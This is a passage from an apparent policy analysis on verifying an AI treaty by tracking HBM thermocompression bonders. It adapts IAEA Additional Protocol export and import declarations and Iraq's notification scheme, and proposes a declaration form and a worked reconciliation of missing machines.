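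Two features of the annex would worry a memory maker. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret would have to pursue an individual. Member states also get routine access to each other's declarations. If an AI treaty applied the same rule to bonders, Micron's home government would receive a list of SK hynix's machines. The treaty would do better to keep the full list within the inspectorate and give governments only totals and inspection results. A government deciding whether to withhold service from a plant would reasonably want to see more, so the treaty could allow the inspectorate to release that plant's records once it had found evidence of a violation.

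Treaty parties could also pay toolmakers to report. Suppose they paid 5% of a bonder's price, or about 150 million won per machine, for reports over its lifetime. A toolmaker would get 2.25 billion won on an order of 15 machines. If 40% of the price is profit, losing that order would cost it 18 billion won, so the payment would be worthwhile only if reporting reduced the chance of winning the order by less than one in eight. The reduction could plausibly be that small when all makers have the same duty to report, but not when a customer can easily find one that doesn't. The scheme would be cheap for the parties, at $38 million for a year's sales, based on ASMPT's estimate of about $760 million for the 2025 market.

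Toolmakers should be paid only for reports that inspectors can check. Otherwise, a toolmaker could collect money for resubmitting last year's addresses. The Select Committee also wants to pay individual whistleblowers, including people in China, for information about serious export violations. An engineer who reported a secret packaging line could lose a career or face prison, so a useful reward would have to be large, and the monitor might have to help the engineer's family leave the country.

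## Export declarations for packaging tools on the nuclear model

A toolmaker's report is most useful if inspectors can check it, and an easy way to check it is to compare it with a second report from the country that received the machine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons, already does this. It receives regular lists of exported nuclear equipment and can ask the buyer's government to confirm that an item arrived. TC bonders for HBM would be easier to count, because the world buys only a few hundred a year, but they are also easier to move than most reactor equipment.

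### What the Additional Protocol requires

In the early 1990s, inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme had relied heavily on imported equipment. The IAEA's board responded with a voluntary reporting scheme in 1993, and in 1997 it approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a binding agreement that each state concludes separately with the agency.

Under Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), the exporting state reports the identity, quantity, export date, and intended location of use in the receiving state for every export of a listed item. It files these reports quarterly, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The importing state has to confirm an export only if the IAEA asks, and then has 60 days to answer. The first printing left it unclear whose information the importer was confirming. A list of corrections,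 the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), specifies that the information comes from another state.

This timetable would be slow for tracking bonders. If a state exports an item on 1 January, the IAEA may not learn of it until 30 May, and may not get the importer's answer until late July. In those seven months, one slow bonder put to work immediately could stack the memory for about 8,000 accelerators.

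Annex II of the protocol lists the equipment in seven groups, from reactors to uranium conversion plants. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, traces this list to the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states. The IAEA's board borrowed the Trigger List to avoid negotiating a new one. Many entries cover only items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so a vessel made to hold a reactor core is listed but an ordinary steel vessel is not. A few entries use measurements, such as the one for graphite, which covers only graphite that is pure and dense enough, and only when exports to one country exceed 30 tonnes a year. The exporting government decides whether the graphite is for a reactor.

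A separate list, Annex I, covers 15 activities inside a state, nearly all of them manufacturing, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes. Each year, states describe the scale of these activities at each location. Without this list, a country that made equipment for its own use would not have to report it.

The importer's confirmation also affects where inspectors can go. They can ask to visit a location that the importing state has confirmed, normally with 24 hours' notice, and to see the shipping records there. If only the exporting state has reported the address, they can generally ask only to take environmental samples, such as soil or dust. Stacking memory leaves no trace comparable to uranium dust, so a treaty covering bonders should let inspectors visit an address that either state has reported.

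The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample forms from an imaginary state, Ruritania. In one, Ruritania declares the export of three lasers and gives their serial numbers, their manufacturer, and the name and address of the company that will use them. In another, Ruritania confirms that 24 numbered control rods reached its reactor on 1 November 2001. A state with no exports still files a form marked "Nothing to declare", so the agency can tell a quarter without exports from a late report. An importer that is still waiting for an item writes "not received".

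### How the IAEA uses the reports

Analysts cross-check exporters' and importers' declarations. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, report that this has helped to detect anomalies and prompt investigations. If public trade data show a nuclear export missing from the exporter's declaration, the IAEA can ask the state in writing to explain and may then request access. The declarations also help the agency build timelines, which have sometimes shown when an activity started or stopped and sometimes contradicted other information it had received. Goodman and Stern don't give the number of such cases, so it is hard to judge how often the method finds something serious.

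The IAEA can evaluate the exporting state too. *States reporting of Annex II exports (AP)*, by Sevini, Idinger and colleagues, describes a check on whether a state's manufacturing is in proportion to its own nuclear programme plus its declared exports. An unexplained surplus could mean that the state has left out some exports or is building something it has not declared.

By 2023 about 180 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and roughly 135 of them had an Additional Protocol in force. But a couple of the states without one had substantial nuclear fuel activities, according to Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*. States that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which parts of the protocol to accept. A treaty on bonders couldn't make a similar exception for states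 with advanced chip industries, because those states could cheat most easily. Voluntary reporting has done worse: Goodman and Stern note that 35 states and the European Union had joined the 1993 voluntary scheme by 2022 but that few had submitted reports, apparently because a binding duty to report had replaced it.

States with a protocol also leave items out of their declarations. Sevini and colleagues mention parts of larger plants, which governments sometimes think they do not need to declare, and components sent to a laboratory or pilot project. For bonders, the equivalent omissions would be replacement heaters and machines lent to customers for testing. Annex II also does not cover transfers of technology, such as design drawings.

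The list in Annex II is out of date. It has none of the ten items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had added to its Trigger List by 2019. Amending the annex should be fairly easy, because the IAEA's board can do it on the advice of an expert group, without asking each state to ratify the change. Yet as of 2023 nobody had formally proposed an amendment. A committee that considered an update from 2005 to 2007 met six times and could not agree on any recommendation. Bonders change much faster than reactors, so a list of them would need a review every year, and the experts' changes would need to take effect unless a set number of parties objected.

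### Iraq's import mechanism and the IAEA's company outreach

The UN Security Council imposed a stricter system on Iraq. Resolution 1051 of March 1996 required both Iraq and the exporting states to notify a joint unit of UN and IAEA inspectors of planned deliveries of listed dual-use items. The resolution presented this as a way to share information, not as a licensing system. Unlike the Additional Protocol, it required both sides to report before delivery, without waiting for a request.

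Inspectors could notice a mismatch if only one side reported a delivery, but they had nothing to compare if both sides concealed it. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. Two months later Hans Blix, who led the UN team, told the Security Council that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines in breach of the sanctions. It is harder to judge what the mechanism caught. Broad sanctions already limited what Iraq could lawfully buy, so the Iraqi case is a poor guide to how notification would work in a normal market.

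The earlier inspections in Iraq also put pressure on suppliers. In an interview series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, one speaker recalls that inspectors decided to publish the names of companies whose equipment they had found, even though export controls had not covered that equipment. The decision was controversial, but the speaker thinks it helped persuade states to cooperate. A treaty on bonders could instead promise not to publish the names of makers that had declared their machines on time.

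Declarations record only completed sales, but a secret programme often has to approach several companies before one agrees to sell. The IAEA therefore began collecting information in 2006 on purchase enquiries that companies had refused. According to *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen 2009), it had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007, and several were supplying details of export refusals and unfulfilled enquiries. The states take part voluntarily, and the IAEA keeps the information confidential. Tarvainen ran the IAEA unit that analysed nuclear trade. The agency had set up the unit after Libya's secret weapons programme came to light in December 2003. It had noticed weak signs of that programme earlier but had not known whether they mattered.

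There is no public tally of what the outreach has caught. Outreach can reveal an attempted purchase before any equipment moves, which export declarations cannot. But it misses buyers whose story convinces the first company they approach, and companies willing to sell without asking questions. Tarvainen also points out that a government may not know what happens in free-trade zones on its territory, where controls can be minimal, so it may unintentionally leave a shipment out of its declarations.

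The same programme should be easier to run for bonders, because fewer than a dozen firms make the leading machines and a buyer would soon have to approach several of them. A single odd enquiry about HBM bonders means little, but if Hanmi, ASMPT and Shinkawa each turned away the same unknown company, the monitor would have a good lead. Makers might also share enquiries they refused more readily than sales records, since a would-be buyer is not yet a customer and may not have signed a confidentiality agreement.

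### A declaration form for bonders

A list for bonders should define a TC bonder by its performance rather than with the words "especially designed". Under that wording, Hanmi could truthfully say that it designed a machine to attach processors, even if the owner could use it to stack memory. The entry could instead cover, for example, any machine that can press and heat a die and place it within 3 micrometres of its target in 99.7% of cases. The TC bonders sold for HBM are accurate to about 2 micrometres, while Besi lists its standard flip-chip machine at 5. Separate entries would cover hybrid bonders and the wafer bonders used in HBM plants.

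A maker could evade that limit by selling a bonder with software that restricts its accuracy to 3.5 micrometres, then removing the restriction later. The definition should therefore cover the best accuracy the machine can reach with any parts or software its maker supplies. An upgrade that takes an older machine past the limit should count as a new delivery.

The draft AI treaty would have its agency track transfers of packaging equipment but does not specify a form for declaring them. The form proposed below includes serial numbers, as in the protocol, and requires notice from both the exporter and the importer, as under Resolution 1051.

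| Entry | What it records | Who files it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Model, serial numbers of the machine and its bond heads, buyer, user, site, planned date | Maker's government | 10 days before shipment |
| Arrival and installation | The same serial numbers, the actual site and the dates | Host government | 30 days after arrival, then 30 days after installation |
| Move, loan or resale | Old and new site, old and new owner | Host government, and the new host if the machine crosses a border | Before the move |
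| Scrapping | Date, witness, and what happened to the bond heads and control boards | Host government | 30 days afterwards |
| Service visit | Machine, site, date, bond count and work done | Maker's government | Monthly |
| Important spare part | Serial numbers of the new heater, control board or bond head, of the part it replaces and of the machine | Both governments | Monthly |

The host government has to file without waiting for a request. This would be less of a burden than for some goods, because ASMPT's market estimate implies sales of only about 350 TC bonders in 2025, and a few analysts could match every one. The delivery entry also has to cover sales within a country, since many of Hanmi's machines go to SK hynix and never leave Korea.

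Service visits have their own entry because a visit gives a more recent address than the delivery notice. Spare parts have one because nuclear exporters often overlook components. The form leaves out yields and recipes because the monitor doesn't need them to find a machine.

### Following up twelve missing bonders

This example uses invented numbers. Since the treaty began, makers have declared 120 bonders shipped to one country. The host government declares 100 installed and 8 scrapped. The number unaccounted for is

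120 − (100 + 8) = 12.

The monitor should match serial numbers before comparing totals, because undeclared machines can hide missing ones. In this example, every machine on the host's list matches a maker's entry, so 12 are missing. If 3 of the 100 installed bonders instead had serial numbers that no maker had declared, 15 of the makers' machines would be missing, but the totals would still differ by only 12. Those 3 would also need explaining, since they might have come from a supplier outside the treaty.

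The monitor would do best to ask the makers about an inconsistency before it asks the host. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally lets a state explain an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. But a lorry can take a bonder away overnight, so a letter to the host could give a cheat time to move or hide it. The makers' delivery and service records may resolve several cases without alerting the host. The monitor can then ask the host about the rest and request a visit if the answers don't satisfy it.

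| Result of the follow-up (invented) | Bonders | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In transit or at customs on the reporting date | 4 | Shipping papers, then an arrival entry |
| Still in crates at a declared plant | 3 | An inspector reads the serial numbers |
| Returned to the maker or sold abroad | 2 | A matching entry from the other country |
| Shipment cancelled after the maker had declared it | 1 | The maker's order book and a check of its warehouse |
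| No explanation yet | 2 | None |

Two bonders are too many for the monitor to dismiss as a clerical error, but even these last two may have an innocent explanation. A plant may have stripped both for parts without formally scrapping them, or a bankrupt owner may have sold them without telling the government. If the maker's records show that its engineers installed both at the same declared plant in March, inspectors could ask to see that floor, the transport documents and any remains. If the plant ordered a heater for one of the bonders in the past month, somebody is probably still using that machine.

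The 8 scrapped machines need checking too, because an owner could easily hide a bonder by declaring it scrapped. An inspector or the maker's engineer should watch the owner destroy the bond heads and control boards.

The 100 installed machines may not all be where the host says they are either. If 5 of them are really somewhere else and an inspector checks *n* of the 100 at random, the chance of missing all five is

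C(95, *n*) / C(100, *n*),

where C(*a*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* machines from *a*. With 20 checks the inspector has a 68% chance of finding at least one absence, and with 45 checks about 95%. Since bonders stand together in a few plants, 45 checks might take only three or four visits. The inspector should read the serial number on the bond head as well as the one on the frame, in case the owner has put a false plate on an older machine.

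### What the declarations would miss

The largest gap at first would be the machines that makers shipped before the agreement. The Additional Protocol's export duty does not cover earlier sales. Nuclear inspectors can partly compensate by looking for nuclear material, but a monitor of bonders has only the machines to look for. ASMPT alone says it has more than 500 TC bonding systems in mass production. If the world had a total of 1,500 and makers could not locate 5% of them, 75 bonders would be missing from the start, far more than the 12 in the example. The treaty should therefore begin with a full list of past sales from the makers and a full inventory from each host, which the monitor could check against each other.

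A second gap is domestic production. Besi's Chinese plant and China's PrecisioNext could supply Chinese customers without exporting anything. The equivalent of Annex I would require each state to declare its bonder factories and how many machines each factory made. Inspectors could then apply the check that Sevini, Idinger and colleagues describe for nuclear equipment. If a factory made 60 bonders, delivered 50 and had 4 more in its warehouse than at the start of the year, it would have to explain the other 6. A government that ran a secret bonder factory would not declare it, so inspectors would have to look for unusual purchases of cameras, motors and ceramic heaters.

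Resale is hard to track because the maker may have no part in it. Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards*, studied foreign parts in drones used against Ukraine and found that second-hand markets complicate controls even more than ordinary sales do. They warn that the same problems could weaken reporting to the IAEA. Hundreds of Japanese lathes sold to Chinese companies later disappeared through resale. The host would have to make bonder owners report every sale and move, and relocation locks would help enforce that rule. However, an owner who never needed the maker again could still sell a bonder without reporting it.

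Comparing export and import declarations can fail completely when the supplier is outside the treaty. If only the importer reports the sale, the monitor sees a machine with no matching export declaration. If neither side reports it, as apparently happened with Iraq's rocket engines, the monitor has no record of the sale, and the only early sign might be enquiries that other toolmakers refused.

Finally, an owner might adapt an ordinary bonder to HBM. A flip-chip machine rated at 5 micrometres would be off the list, but technicians could fit better cameras and a heated bond head, then run it slowly. Burkhard and Faragasso found that states seeking controlled goods adapt to narrowly worded lists. Extending the list to 5 micrometres would catch more of these machines, along with many that only package ordinary chips. A compromise would require only the delivery entry for machines rated between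 3 and 5 micrometres, and would list bond heads and upgrade kits separately. Orders for nozzles the size of an HBM die could also reveal an adapted machine.

### The minimum set of supplier states

The TechInsights figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how many countries a useful scheme would need. The table assigns ASMPT to Singapore and includes only makers with a published share.

| Supplier states taking part | Share of HBM TC bonder revenue | What joining adds |
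|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 84.3% | Hanmi, SEMES and Hanwha |
| South Korea and Japan | 89.9% | Shinkawa and Toray, including many older machines |
| South Korea, Japan and Singapore | 95.5% | ASMPT, Kulicke and Soffa |
| The same with the Netherlands and Austria | 95.5% | Besi's hybrid bonders and EV Group's wafer bonders |

Much of the remaining 4.5% probably belongs to Hanwha, Toray, and Kulicke and Soffa, whose home countries are already in the table. But a buyer who wanted to cheat would choose a supplier that doesn't report, so the 95.5% share of sales doesn't measure the chance of catching a cheat. The 2025 shares are also a poor guide to how quickly Chinese makers will improve.

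Covering TC bonders therefore requires declarations from at least South Korea, Japan and Singapore, and declarations from the Netherlands and Austria become necessary as memory plants adopt hybrid bonding. Whether Malaysia must also declare exports depends on how the treaty words the duty. Under the nuclear model, the state that an item leaves has to report it, so Malaysia would declare the machines that Besi ships from its plant there. If the treaty instead required each maker's home government to report all of the company's deliveries worldwide, the Netherlands could report those machines, provided Dutch law gave it access to the Malaysian records.

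China matters most as a host and as a possible source of undeclared machines. If it joined, the monitor could fully reconcile the five supplier states' export declarations with China's arrival notices and factory declarations. If it stayed out, the supplier states could still declare every bonder they sent there, just as the IAEA learns about states without a protocol from those that export to them. The monitor would then have the first address of each foreign machine, and a later address for any that the makers' engineers still serviced, but it would have no Chinese inventory to check these records against.
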